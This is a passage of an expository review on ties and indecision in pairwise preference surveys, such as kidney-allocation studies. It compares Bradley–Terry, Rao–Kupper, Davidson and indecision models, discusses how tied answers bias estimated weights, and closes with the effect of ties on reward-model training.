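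Consumer researchers have studied the same question with products, where declining to choose is normal. Dhar (1997) argues in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* that people are more likely to put off a choice when the options are close in attractiveness. Options can be close because they barely differ or because large advantages cancel out, so we can't tell from closeness alone why people hesitate. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir had emphasised the second possibility in 1992, with evidence that people have trouble deciding when neither option is better in every way.

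In the experiments in *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson found that a no-choice option took the largest proportion of picks from products that were average on every attribute and from products that lay between two extremes. If people had deferred at random, it would have taken the same proportion from every product, and the forced answers would still have given the right relative shares. Dhar and Simonson suggest that people who have to choose use middling products to avoid a difficult decision, because such products are easy to justify, and that people who can decline no longer need to do this.

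In the kidney survey, a similar habit would favour a patient who is middling in age, drinking and number of dependents over one who is very young but has no dependents. A researcher would then conclude that the person values moderation in patients, when they actually wanted to avoid a hard trade-off. The size of the effect in shopping may not carry over to transplants, but the mechanism only requires a difficult choice and one option that feels safer to defend.

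People may choose more consistently when they are not forced to answer. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) reports two economics experiments with real goods. In one condition participants had to choose, and in the other they could pay a small cost to defer. The choices people made when they could defer were generally more consistent with one another on several measures. Some improvement is expected, because people who defer the hardest decisions have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. The result still suggests that part of the inconsistency in ordinary experiments comes from requiring an answer.

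Costa‐Gomes and colleagues also compared two explanations of the overall pattern of choices and deferrals when people were allowed to defer. In the standard account of rational choice, a person can rank all the goods. In the account that fitted better, a person's preferences are incomplete, meaning that they can rank only some pairs of goods, and they choose only when one good beats everything else on offer. This matches the philosophers' picture of a person who has definite preferences in some comparisons and none in others. It doesn't show which philosophical explanation is right, because people who are merely uncertain would defer on the same choices.

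### Hesitation in people who do answer

People can also be torn and answer anyway. Flanigan and Si looked for such hesitation in transcripts of 20 interviews about kidney allocation, which Vijay Keswani and colleagues had conducted for another study. Each participant had talked through three comparisons. Flanigan and Si coded the transcripts, by hand and separately with a language model, for five signs of indecision: saying the choice is hard, changing one's mind mid-sentence, going back and forth at length, hedging, and expressing discomfort at having to choose.

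Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one sign of indecision, 8 of them in two or all three of their comparisons. The other 10 showed signs in exactly one, so between 26 and 34 of the 60 comparisons contained some sign of indecision. Participants in Study 1 chose the coin in 30% of their answers, so people may hesitate more often than they would decline to choose, but the two samples and their questions differ too much for a direct comparison.

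The criteria were generous. The codebook counts phrases such as "probably" and "I guess" when they come before a choice, but many people talk like that about decisions they are comfortable with. Weighing both sides at length also counts, although an interview that asks people to explain themselves encourages this, and people who do it may still reach a firm view. The recoding makes it likely that forced answers often follow some hesitation, but it doesn't show how often that hesitation left the person without a preference.

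### The case for forcing

The main advantage of forcing an answer is that it can reveal weak preferences people would otherwise keep to themselves. On the tenth question in Study 1, more than half of the group with the coin option used it, which left only 27 definite answers. The forced group gave 60 answers, 54 to 6 in favour of one patient. If most of the people who used the coin also leaned towards that patient, then the forced question recovered their weak preference.

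How useful a weak preference is depends on what it is used for. In a tie-breaker like the one Freedman and colleagues built, a slight preference that nearly everybody shares may be a better guide than nothing, since the kidney has to go to someone. But a model can overestimate the strength of that preference, as happened with the patients who differed by one drink a week.

The other argument is that thinking about a hard question is tiring, and an option like "no opinion" lets people skip the work. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means giving an answer that is just good enough to move on. Flanigan and Si acknowledge this problem with their own proposal to let people report indecision. Their simulations assume that people report it accurately, but real people may overuse the option to save effort.

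*The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) reports nine experiments in three household surveys. People were more likely to choose "no opinion" if they had less education, put little effort into answering, or answered in secret rather than aloud. People also chose it more often on questions that came later in the survey, which suggests that not everyone who chose it really lacked an opinion.

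Krosnick and colleagues then tested whether leaving out the "no opinion" option made the data worse. They found that it didn't, judging by how consistently people answered over time and how they responded to a deliberate change in the question. They conclude that offering the option may not improve the data and may prevent researchers from measuring some meaningful opinions. Later survey research has produced contradictory results on this point.

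Their measures of quality are of limited use for preference models. Consistency over time shows that an answer isn't random, but someone who always picks the lighter drinker out of habit when undecided is consistent too. The experiments also concern opinions in household surveys, where respondents may never have thought about the topic. Someone who feels torn after reading about two patients is in a different position from someone who can't be bothered to form a view.

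Study 1 offers a limited check on whether fatigue led people to choose the coin. Participants chose it 89 times in the first five questions, 101 times in the next five and 85 times in the last five, so there was no steady rise like the one Krosnick and colleagues found in longer interviews. But everyone saw the pairs in the same order, so easier comparisons at the end could have hidden an effect of fatigue, and 15 short questions may be too few to tire anyone.

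Letting people decline doesn't guarantee that their remaining answers are meaningful, either. In *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, Jepsen and Jensen (2026) asked 92 volunteers to compare recordings cleaned up by different noise-removal systems. In one task, listeners heard three clips, two of them identical, and correctly picked the odd one out 70% of the time. In the other, they said which of two clips they preferred or chose "no preference", and they stated a preference in 68% of trials.

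These rates are similar only before correcting for guessing, since a listener who hears no difference will still find the odd clip a third of the time by chance. If everyone who couldn't hear a difference guessed, listeners would have heard one in about 55% of trials. That would mean they sometimes stated a preference between clips they couldn't tell apart, even though they were free to say they had none. The comparison is rough because finding the odd clip among three is harder than comparing two. Kidney surveys don't have this problem because the differences between patients are printed on the screen, but participants still have to judge whether a difference matters.

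Some findings favour forcing an answer and others count against it, perhaps partly because the studies differed in what people gained or lost by declining. Costa-Gomes and colleagues charged people for deferring, so people had no reason to defer out of laziness. In a household survey, answering "no opinion" carries no charge and saves the respondent some thought. In Study 1, choosing the coin took one click, the same as picking a patient, but spared people the work of weighing the two lives against each other.

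## Models that give a tie its own probability

The Bradley–Terry model splits all of the probability between the two patients, leaving none for the choice to flip a coin. Study 1 cast doubt on dropping such ties and on counting them as half-votes. Statisticians can instead extend the choice rule so that the probabilities of "A", "B" and "tie" add up to one, then fit the weights to every answer, including ties. Each extension makes a different assumption about when ties happen, and so implies a different account of what a tie means.

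### Differences too small to notice

In 1967, Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model by adding one number, a threshold α. In the derivation given earlier, the person perceives the true difference d = u(A) − u(B) plus some random error, and picks A whenever the result is above zero. Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge whose senses aren't sharp enough will miss small differences. In their model, the person picks A if the perceived difference is above α, picks B if it is below −α, and declares a tie if it falls in between.

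The person now picks A when d plus the error exceeds α, which is the same as d − α plus the error exceeding zero. That is the old rule with d reduced by α, and the same argument works for B:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − α)))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(d + α))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

With α = 0, ties disappear and the Bradley–Terry model returns. A researcher can estimate α from the answers along with the weights. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, instead set α by assuming that two equally good options tie half the time. Each option must then win a quarter of the time, so 1 / (1 + exp(α)) = 1/4 and α = ln 3, or about 1.10. With the weights from the running example, this threshold corresponds to a difference of 22 years of age or 1.6 dependents. The random error in the perceived difference has a standard deviation of about 1.8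 on the same scale, so it can easily mask even a difference this large.

The model comes from research in which "not noticing" was meant literally. According to Agresti (1992), Rao and Kupper illustrated the model with data from a 1958 experiment on 30 secretaries. *A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* (2013) still describes the threshold as a judge's inability to tell two items apart. In the kidney survey, both ages are on the screen, so the threshold has to mean that the person sees the difference but doesn't think it matters enough. The formula is the same either way, so you can't tell from a good fit which is happening.

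### A tie as a third option

Davidson's 1970 model starts from Luce's axiom, under which the odds between two options depend only on their strengths, whatever else is on offer. If the strength of a patient is exp(u), then P(A) / P(B) = exp(u(A)) / exp(u(B)) = exp(d), even when the person may also declare a tie. Rao and Kupper's model violates this axiom, as the worked case below shows.

The axiom doesn't say how common ties should be. Davidson added the requirement that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product. This makes ties most common when the two patients are equally likely to win, and rare when one nearly always wins. Writing the constant of proportionality as 2ν gives

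P(tie) = 2ν × √(P(A) × P(B))

By Luce's axiom, P(A) = k × exp(u(A)) and P(B) = k × exp(u(B)) for some k. The tie probability is then k × 2ν × exp((u(A) + u(B)) / 2), and k has to make the three probabilities add up to one. The result is

P(A) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)) + 2ν × exp((u(A) + u(B)) / 2))

with the same denominator for B and for a tie. If the patients are equal, the odds of a tie against a definite answer are ν to 1, so ν = 1 makes equals tie half the time. Setting ν = 0 removes ties and gives Bradley–Terry again.

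The last term in the denominator is what the choice rule would give for a third option whose utility is the average of the two patients' utilities plus a bonus of ln(2ν). A fair coin that decides between A and B has that average as its expected utility. Davidson's formula can therefore be read as describing a person who treats "flip a coin" as a real alternative and values it at its expected utility plus a bonus for fairness or for not having to decide. With ν = 1 the bonus is 0.69, almost exactly the value of one dependent in the running example. Davidson didn't derive the model this way, but this reading suits a survey that offers a coin flip, and it doesn't assume that anyone failed to notice a difference between the patients.

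### One comparison under three models

Suppose two patients are alike except that A is 20 years younger. With a weight of −0.05 per year, d = 1. If equal patients would tie half the time, the models predict:

| Model | Picks A | Tie | Picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.731 | none | 0.269 |
| Rao–Kupper (α = ln 3) | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 |
| Davidson (ν = 1) | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 |

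Among definite answers, the odds in favour of A are 2.72 to 1 under both Bradley–Terry and Davidson, as Luce's axiom requires, and 4.35 to 1 under Rao–Kupper. Rao–Kupper's threshold turns a larger share of B's wins than of A's into ties, because B wins only through error, and most of those wins are narrow.

As the patients become less alike, the probability of a tie also falls faster under Rao–Kupper than under Davidson. At d = 3, Rao–Kupper predicts a tie 11% of the time and Davidson 30%. For large d, the probability shrinks in proportion to exp(−d) under Rao–Kupper and exp(−d/2) under Davidson.

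These comparisons exaggerate how much the choice of model matters in practice, because they hold the utilities fixed. When a researcher fits both models to the same answers, Davidson's utilities can come out larger. At d = 1.5, Davidson's model predicts 0.461, 0.436 and 0.103, close to Rao–Kupper's figures for d = 1. Telling the two models apart would take many answers about clearly unequal patients. The size of a fitted weight is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it.

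In both models, a recorded tie is evidence that two utilities are close, so fitting pulls them together. Chen and colleagues derive the strength of this pull in their work on training language models. At d = 1 and with the parameters above, one tie pulls about three times as hard under Rao–Kupper as under Davidson.

### Five meanings of indecision

Both models assume that ties become more common as the utilities get closer. The previous section gave reasons to doubt that closeness is the whole story, and McElfresh and colleagues turned several of those reasons into competing models. In each one, the person gives a score to picking A, to picking B and to flipping the coin. Random disturbances of the usual Gumbel kind then shift the three scores, and the person gives the answer with the highest total. The probability of an answer is therefore the exponential of its score divided by the sum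 of the three exponentials. The models differ only in the scores, where λ is a threshold estimated for each person:

| Model | The person is undecided when | Score for picking A | Score for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | the utilities are too close | u(A) − u(B) | λ |
| Max-δ | the utilities are too far apart | u(A) − u(B) | 2 × \|u(A) − u(B)\| − λ |
| Min-U | neither patient is good enough | u(A) | λ |
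| Max-U | both patients are very good | u(A) | 2 × the lower utility − λ |
| Dom | neither patient is better on every feature | A's smallest advantage on any feature | λ |

The score for picking B always mirrors the one for A.

Min-δ is the familiar idea of near-equivalence. It is also Davidson's model in a different notation. Dividing the top and bottom of Davidson's formula by exp((u(A) + u(B)) / 2) gives

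P(A) = exp(d/2) / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2ν)

and Min-δ gives

P(A) = exp(d) / (exp(d) + exp(−d) + exp(λ))

Davidson's model and Min-δ are identical if Davidson's utility difference is twice that of Min-δ and 2ν = exp(λ). Under Min-δ without random disturbances, the person flips the coin whenever the difference is below λ, which is the same as Rao and Kupper's rule. But Rao and Kupper add randomness to the perceived difference and then apply the threshold, while in Min-δ McElfresh and colleagues add a separate disturbance to the score of each answer, including the coin.

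The disturbances change what λ means. McElfresh and colleagues write that a person with λ at or below zero is never indecisive under Min-δ, and in their appendix they consider only positive values. That claim holds only without disturbances. When disturbances are included and the two patients are equal, λ = 0 makes all three scores equal, so the person chooses to flip a coin a third of the time. Limiting λ to positive values therefore rules out people who flip a coin between equal patients less than a third of the time.

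Max-δ predicts a coin flip when one patient is a much better candidate than the other. McElfresh and colleagues call the model counter-intuitive and include it for completeness.

Min-U and Max-U depend on how good both patients are, so under these models ties contain information that forced choices can't provide. Under Min-U, someone who thinks both patients are poor candidates flips the coin more often than someone who thinks both are excellent. The survey's wording doesn't fit this reading well, because the coin flip still gives the kidney to one of the two, and a person who thinks neither should have it gains nothing by choosing the coin flip. An option to pass the kidney to the next patient on the list would have tested the idea more directly.

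The score printed for Max-U in the main text doesn't match the model's verbal description. According to the description, the person is undecided when both utilities exceed λ. Under the printed score, the lower utility must exceed λ by at least the gap between the two utilities, so both patients must be good and also fairly close in utility. The appendix proves that Max-U matches its description, but the proof uses a different score.

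Dom is the only one of the five that uses individual features. In the earlier hard case, where age is worth 0.75 to the younger patient and a child is worth 0.70 to the older, the smallest advantage is −0.70 for the younger patient and −0.75 for the older. For two patients who differ only by one year of age, the figures are 0 and −0.05. A person with λ = −0.5 will tend to flip the coin in the first case and pick somebody in the second, although the difference in utility is 0.05 both times. So Dom, unlike Min-δ, can distinguish conflict from indifference.

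It does this crudely, because it uses only the smallest advantage. If A is younger than B and otherwise identical, A's smallest advantage is zero, and the odds of picking A rather than flipping the coin are the same whether A is younger by one year or by 40. Dominance is also rare, since with features drawn at random as in the survey, one patient is younger, drinks less and has more dependents in only about 13% of pairs. A negative λ relaxes the requirement, but only by letting a patient be slightly worse on every feature.

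### What undecided people do when they must choose

To apply these models to people who had no coin option, McElfresh and colleagues use the two-stage account described earlier, in which an undecided person reconsiders with probability q or picks at random with probability 1 − q.

The formula follows from this description. Let p(A), p(B) and p(tie) be the probabilities when the coin is available. A person who must choose ends up with A either by arriving there directly or by being undecided first:

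P(A when forced) = p(A) + p(tie) × [ q × p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)) + (1 − q) / 2 ]

Someone who always reconsiders just repeats the process until it gives A or B, so they pick A with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). The formula can therefore also take the form

P(A when forced) = q × p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)) + (1 − q) × (p(A) + p(tie) / 2)

In the earlier example, always reconsidering gave 90% and always picking at random gave 78%. A person who does each half the time picks A in 84% of cases.

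The equation printed in the paper swaps q and 1 − q relative to the verbal description, so that q multiplies the random picks. The appendix repeats the error. The swap wouldn't change how well a model fits, because q can take any value between 0 and 1 and both versions cover the same predictions. It does change how to interpret a fitted q as a fact about people, since 0.2 would mean mostly random picks under the verbal description and mostly reconsidering under the printed equation.

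The formula also implies that forced answers can distinguish the five models' explanations of why people hesitate only to the extent that undecided people pick at random. If q = 1, the coin's score drops out, along with λ. Under Min-δ, the probability of picking A then becomes exp(d) / (exp(d) + exp(−d)), which is the Bradley–Terry model with the difference doubled. Max-δ gives the same formula, although it makes the opposite assumption about when people are undecided. Min-U and Max-U, as printed in the main text, both reduce to Bradley–Terry with the ordinary difference.

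### Fitting the models to people

McElfresh and colleagues tested the models on their larger survey, Study 2, which gave each person 40 random comparisons. One group could flip a coin and the other had to choose. Three or four extra questions checked attention by asking whether the kidney should go to a 30-year-old with two dependents or to a patient who had already died. Removing the people who chose the dead patient at least once left 132 participants in each group. McElfresh and colleagues then excluded another 26 people from the coin group, about a fifth of it, who never flipped the coin and so showed no indecision to explain.

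For each remaining person, they fitted every model to 20 randomly chosen answers and tested it on the other 20. They compared the five models with a standard logit (the Bradley–Terry model with a linear utility), with random guessing, and with a small neural network. The figures below are medians across participants of the average log-likelihood per held-out answer, along with the number of people for whom each model did best:

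| Model | Forced group: median | Forced group: best for | Coin group: median | Coin group: best for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | −0.47 | 26 | −0.85 | 29 |
| Max-δ | −0.47 | 31 | −0.90 | 11 |
| Min-U | −0.56 | 1 | −0.88 | 8 |
| Max-U | −0.55 | 1 | −0.83 | 22 |
| Dom | −0.58 | 2 | −0.95 | 0 |
| Standard logit | −0.55 | 4 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Random guessing | −0.69 | 6 | −1.10 | 1 |
| Neural network | −0.49 | 61 | −1.15 | 30 |

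A log-likelihood of −0.69 corresponds to giving each answer a probability of 50%, −0.55 to about 58%, and −0.47 to about 63%. The two groups' figures aren't comparable, because it is harder to predict one of three answers than one of two.

In the forced group, Min-δ and Max-δ predict clearly better than the standard logit. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that indecision models describe people's decisions more accurately even when people can't express indecision. But the better predictions are weak evidence about indecision, since Min-δ and Max-δ do equally well despite being based on opposite assumptions about when people are undecided. Their equal performance would be expected if people who must choose mostly reconsider, because the two models then make identical predictions.

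The gain may also have a technical cause. The search for the best weights considered only values between −1 and 1. Min-δ and Max-δ double the utility difference in forced answers, so within the same limits they can describe people who answer up to twice as consistently. The scores fit this explanation, with medians of −0.47 for these two models and −0.55 or −0.56 for Min-U, Max-U and the standard logit. If the limits lowered the logit's score, wider ones would let it match Min-δ and Max-δ without any theory of indecision. This is only a possibility, because the paper doesn't give its formula for the logit or the scale on which it measured the features. Refitting the logit with wider limits would settle the question.

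No model is clearly best in the coin group. Max-U has the best median, and Min-δ is the best of the five for the most people. The neural network is best for slightly more people than Min-δ but has the worst median of all. It had only 20 answers to learn from and more than 500 weights between its hidden layers alone. It assigned a probability of about 96% to each answer it was trained on, but did worse than random guessing on the median person's held-out answers.

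Different models came first for different people, which McElfresh and colleagues take to mean that people are indecisive for different reasons. This is plausible, but the spread alone doesn't establish it. The medians of Min-δ and Max-U differ by 0.02 per answer. Over 20 test answers, a gap of that size means the better model gives the person's answers only 1.5 times the probability that the other does, so luck would often decide which came first even if everybody hesitated for the same reason. Random guessing came first for seven people across the two groups, and presumably not all of them answered at random.

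The fitting method adds more noise. The quality of the fit has many peaks, so McElfresh and colleagues kept the best of many candidate settings for each model and person, trying 1,000 in the coin group and 5,000 in the forced group. With three weights and λ to set, 1,000 candidates are about as fine as a grid with five or six values for each. A model can easily lose by 0.02 because none of its candidates landed near the best setting.

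Max-U comes first for 22 people in the coin group but for only one in the forced group. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that some people hesitate over two good patients only when the survey lets them, or that the modelling assumptions are wrong, and they say their data can't show which. The two-stage formula allows a simpler explanation. If people who must choose reconsider when undecided, Max-U and the standard logit make the same predictions about their answers, and the two models do have the same median in the forced group. Max-U could then describe people's hesitation correctly and still predict forced answers no better than the logit.

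McElfresh and colleagues also fitted single models to pooled answers, 20 from each of 100 participants, and tested them on answers from the whole group. With 2,000 answers, the neural network no longer had too little data. In the forced group it barely improved on the best simpler model (−0.51 against −0.52), but in the coin group it scored −0.77 against −0.87. The network doesn't show how it does this, but the gap appears almost entirely where people could flip a coin, which suggests that people choose the coin in regular ways that none of the five models describes.

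### Total evidence and net evidence

One candidate for such a regularity is how much is at stake on each side, which a model loses if it adds up each patient's features before comparing them. The model that Flanigan and Si propose keeps the two sides separate. In its simplest version, each of a person's priorities concerns one feature and has its own weight. The evidence for A is the sum of the weighted advantages that A has over B, and the evidence for B is the sum of those that B has over A. From these they define two quantities (their own names for them are valence and decisiveness):

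total evidence = evidence for A + evidence for B

net evidence = evidence for A − evidence for B

Two thresholds then determine the person's state. If the total is below the first threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total is large enough but the net evidence, ignoring its sign, is smaller than the second threshold multiplied by the total, the person is in conflict. Otherwise they favour the side with more evidence. Some cases with both thresholds at 0.25:

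| Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Total | Net | Net needed for a decision | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.175 | conflict |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.01 | total too small | indifference |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.075 | favours A |

The top two rows are both near-ties in net evidence. The top and bottom rows have exactly the same net evidence, so Bradley–Terry, Rao–Kupper and Davidson would each predict the same answers for both, but the person is torn in one and decided in the other.

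Because the second threshold is multiplied by the total, whether it is met depends on the ratio between the two sides. With a threshold of 0.25, the stronger side needs at least 1.25 / 0.75, or 1.67, times as much evidence as the weaker one. In the top row the ratio is 1.33. Raising the evidence for A from 0.40 to 0.45 would strengthen A's case noticeably but still leave the person in conflict.

That is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, which was a problem for any single threshold on utility. The person in that discussion chose between otherwise identical patients when their ages differed by more than two years, but stayed torn between a 45-year-old parent and a younger childless patient across a 15-year range of the younger patient's age. Flanigan and Si's model can produce both results. When two patients differ only in age, all the evidence favors one of them, so conflict is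 impossible and the person decides once the total is large enough. A total of 0.10 corresponds to two years on the scale of the running example's weights. When having a child counts 0.70 in the older patient's favor, the person is in conflict as long as the other's youth counts for between 0.42 and 1.17, which covers a 15-year range of ages, from about 22 to 37.

To allow for inconsistent answers, Flanigan and Si add randomness through a parameter β, which is larger for more consistent people. If they are not indifferent, and the randomness has the same logistic form as in Bradley–Terry,

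P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (net − second threshold × total)))

P(B) has the same formula with the sign of the net evidence reversed, and the remaining probability is that of reporting conflict. With β = 10, the person in the top row picks A 32% of the time, picks B 6% of the time and reports conflict 62% of the time. This is Rao and Kupper's formula with a threshold that grows with the total evidence. The model reduces to Bradley–Terry when both of Flanigan and Si's thresholds are zero.

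Flanigan and Si consider their notion of indifference close to McElfresh and colleagues' Min-U, and their notion of conflict a hybrid of Max-U and Min-δ. The resemblance is looser than this suggests, because Min-U and Max-U depend on how good the patients are, whereas total evidence depends only on how they differ. Total evidence is zero for two identical 69-year-olds who drink heavily and have no dependents, and also for two identical 30-year-olds with two children each. The model classifies both cases as indifference, so it cannot represent a person who is upset at having to turn away either of two equally deserving parents.

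The boundary of indifference is also unrealistically sharp. Flanigan and Si add randomness only to the choice between picking A, picking B and reporting conflict. A person always reports indifference when their total is just below the first threshold and never does when it is just above. A single real answer on the wrong side of the threshold would have probability zero and make the log-likelihood minus infinity. Flanigan and Si note that one could add the randomness in many other ways. Anyone who fits the model to real ties will have to use one of them.

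Unlike an ordinary linear utility, this model can make different predictions when the same information is divided into features differently. In the running example, the 35-year-old has an advantage of 1.0 for age, and the 55-year-old has advantages of 1.2 for drinking less and 1.4 for dependents. Suppose the researcher replaces age and drinking with one feature, expected years of life, that combines them with the same weights. This leaves an advantage of 0.2 for the older patient and no evidence for the younger one. The difference in utility is still 1.6, so Bradley–Terry makes the same prediction. But the total evidence falls from 3.6 to 1.6, and the conflict between age and drinking disappears. The researcher therefore needs a list of features that matches how the person thinks about the choice, and a survey that records only picks and ties doesn't provide one.

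## Dropping, splitting, forcing or using tied answers

The easiest way to handle tied answers in a survey is to delete them. A researcher could also count each tie as half a vote for each patient, prevent ties by forcing a pick, or fit a model that gives ties their own probability. Depending on the method, the same person's answers can yield estimates that differ by a factor of two.

### What each treatment estimates

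Suppose a person answers exactly as the Rao–Kupper or the Davidson model predicts, with equal patients tying half the time. The true utility difference between two patients is 1 in one comparison and 3 in another. With unlimited answers to each, the estimates would be:

| Treatment of ties | Rao–Kupper person, true 1 | Rao–Kupper person, true 3 | Davidson person, true 1 | Davidson person, true 3 |
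|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.47 | 3.98 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Count half-votes | 0.77 | 2.54 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Force a pick, undecided people flip a coin | 0.77 | 2.54 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Force a pick, undecided people reconsider | 1.47 | 3.98 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Fit the matching tie model | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

If the person follows Davidson's model, dropping ties loses data but still gives correct estimates of their preferences, because the model obeys Luce's axiom. If they follow Rao and Kupper's model, which doesn't obey the axiom, the remaining answers make their preferences look stronger than they are.

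Half-votes err in the other direction. For the Davidson person, they halve every difference exactly, which leaves the trade-offs intact. For the Rao–Kupper person, they shrink small differences proportionally more than large ones, so a consideration three times as strong as another appears 3.3 times as strong.

When a survey forces a pick, the estimate depends on how respondents break ties. Respondents who reconsider produce the same estimate as dropping ties, while those who flip a mental coin produce the same estimate as splitting ties into half-votes, but with more noise. For two equal patients who tie half the time, a survey that forces coin flips needs twice as many questions as one that uses half-votes to reach the same precision.

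Only the tie model gets every figure right, and only because the table assumes that the researcher chose the correct formula.

### When forced people break ties in their own way

Flanigan and Si tested these treatments on simulated people, whose true values are known exactly. Each simulated decision offers five candidates, each with five features set randomly between 0 and 1. A person's values are five weights that add up to one. Flanigan and Si drew 40 such sets of weights, and a program learned each set by active learning, which means it chose its questions based on the answers so far. Before each question, it drew 50 possible comparisons at random and asked the one whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most.

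The people followed the model of total and net evidence from the previous section, with both thresholds at 0.25. When they had a preference, they answered according to Bradley–Terry. When they were indifferent or in conflict, they flipped a fair coin, followed their most important priority that clearly favoured one side, or picked the candidate whose features were most like their own. The program assumed that all answers followed Bradley–Terry.

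Flanigan and Si measured the weight error as the sum of the absolute errors in the five weights, which can be at most 2. The three habits produced errors of 14% to 24% of that maximum, while people who followed Bradley–Terry even when undecided produced almost none. People who fell back on their top priority appeared to give it 0.13 more weight than they really did, on average. People who favoured candidates like themselves appeared to value the features they had.

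Flanigan and Si then let the learned weights choose among the five candidates and measured regret, the utility this cost the person by their own true weights. They report average regret as a share of the typical gap in utility between the best and worst candidate. For worst-case regret, they searched for the five candidates on which the learned weights make their costliest mistake, and compared the loss with the largest gap possible:

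| How undecided people pick | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Similarity to themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because most sets of five candidates contain one that wins under a wide range of weights. A misjudged weight changes the choice mainly when two candidates are nearly equal in value, so choosing the wrong one loses little. Forced answers might therefore be acceptable for automating many routine decisions, but not for reporting how much people care about each feature. If a single bad allocation would be serious, the worst-case losses matter as well as the average.

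Two features of the design affect these figures. Flanigan and Si drew the weights from a distribution that concentrates them heavily, so the largest of the five averages at least 60% of the total. Relying on the top priority therefore does little harm, but it could do more harm for people with more balanced concerns. The program also took the consistency of the answers as given. Fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can treat coin flips partly as a sign of a noisier person, by shrinking all the weights together, but this program could not make that adjustment.

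### When people can report indecision

In a second set of simulations, Flanigan and Si let people say that they were indifferent or in conflict, and compared learners that treated these reports differently. One learner used them and another dropped them. As a benchmark, a third learner received forced answers from ideal people who always follow Bradley–Terry and so never need to break a tie. With both thresholds at 0.4, the results were:

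| Treatment | Weight error after 100 questions (0 to 2) | Average regret after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Use reports of indecision | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Ideal forced answers | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Drop the reports | 0.34 | 1.8% |

The learner that used reports of indecision brought its weight error below 0.05 after about 25 questions, which is few enough for a real survey. At thresholds of 0.6, the error was 0.62 when the learner dropped these reports and 0.012 when it used them. Ideal forced answers did better only at the most extreme thresholds, where people were undecided about almost everything.

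Using reports works better than discarding them, as expected, but it can also work better than ideal forced answers. The kidney example helps show why. The person from the previous section is in conflict unless one side has at least 1.67 times as much evidence as the other, and a child is worth 14 years of age to them. Leaving randomness aside, they choose a parent over a younger childless patient when the age gap is below 8.4 years, choose the younger patient when it is above 23.3 years, and can't decide in between.

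If the researcher drops the undecided answers, any value for the child between 8.4 and 23.3 years fits the remaining answers. Keeping them lets the researcher use both ends of the undecided range to estimate the value. Each end should lie a factor of 1.67 from the true value, so the estimate is the square root of 8.4 × 23.3, which is 14 years. Ideal forced answers have one turning point instead of two, at 14 years, where the answers are most random.

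Asking people to distinguish indifference from conflict made almost no difference to learning speed, so a single "can't decide" option was enough. The learner also didn't need the thresholds in advance, because it learned almost as quickly when it estimated them along with the weights.

The advantage is probably this large partly because the model's boundary of indifference is perfectly sharp. A learner that knows the threshold can therefore tell from each answer, without error, whether the total evidence was above or below it. It can use these answers to rule out weights, while a learner with forced answers has to average out mistakes. Another of Flanigan and Si's results fits this explanation. When they replaced the assumed formula for the noise with a more flexible one, learning from ideal forced answers slowed down, but learning from reports of indecision hardly changed. Adding randomness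 to the boundary would test how much of the gain survives.

The thresholds also make the simulated people very hesitant. A threshold of 0.4 makes them indifferent in roughly two-thirds of comparisons between options with random feature values, before counting any conflicts, while participants in Study 1 flipped the coin in 30% of their answers.

Flanigan and Si acknowledge another limit, besides the assumption that people report indecision honestly. The program chose its own questions, and did so to get a useful mixture of definite and undecided answers. With random questions, which most kidney studies use, the reports might help less. (Active learning has a cost of its own with real respondents, because it tends to seek out close comparisons, on which people's answers are least stable.)

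### Ties in reward models

Developers who train reward models can also count a tie as half a vote for each option. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the usual training objective with a label of 0 or 1 for a definite preference and 0.5 for two equally good options. But if annotators had to choose, developers don't know which of their picks would have been ties.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what this does to the scores. They assume that annotators follow the Rao–Kupper model and pick at random whenever they would have declared a tie. A Bradley–Terry fit then treats half of the tie probability as wins for each response. If d is the true difference between two scores and θ = exp(α), where α is the threshold from the previous section, the fitted difference with unlimited data is

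fitted d = d + ln( (2θ + (1 + θ²) × exp(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ × exp(−d)) )

The second term always has the opposite sign to d, so preferences look weaker than they are. Its size never exceeds ln((1 + θ²) / (2θ)). With θ = 3, which makes equally good responses tie half the time, the limit is 0.51. A true difference of 1 becomes 0.77, as in the table at the start of this section. The order of the responses doesn't change, but the strength of the preference still matters because later training balances gains in score against a penalty for moving away from the original language model.

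How much this matters depends on how often people would declare a tie. For small differences, the formula implies that the fitted value falls short by the square of the tie rate for equally valued options. The shortfall is 25% if people would call such options tied half the time, and 4% if they would do so a fifth of the time. Under Davidson's model, the shortfall would equal the tie rate itself, so 50% and 20%. Liu and colleagues are right about the direction of the bias, but its size depends on which tie model is correct, and we can't tell that from forced answers.

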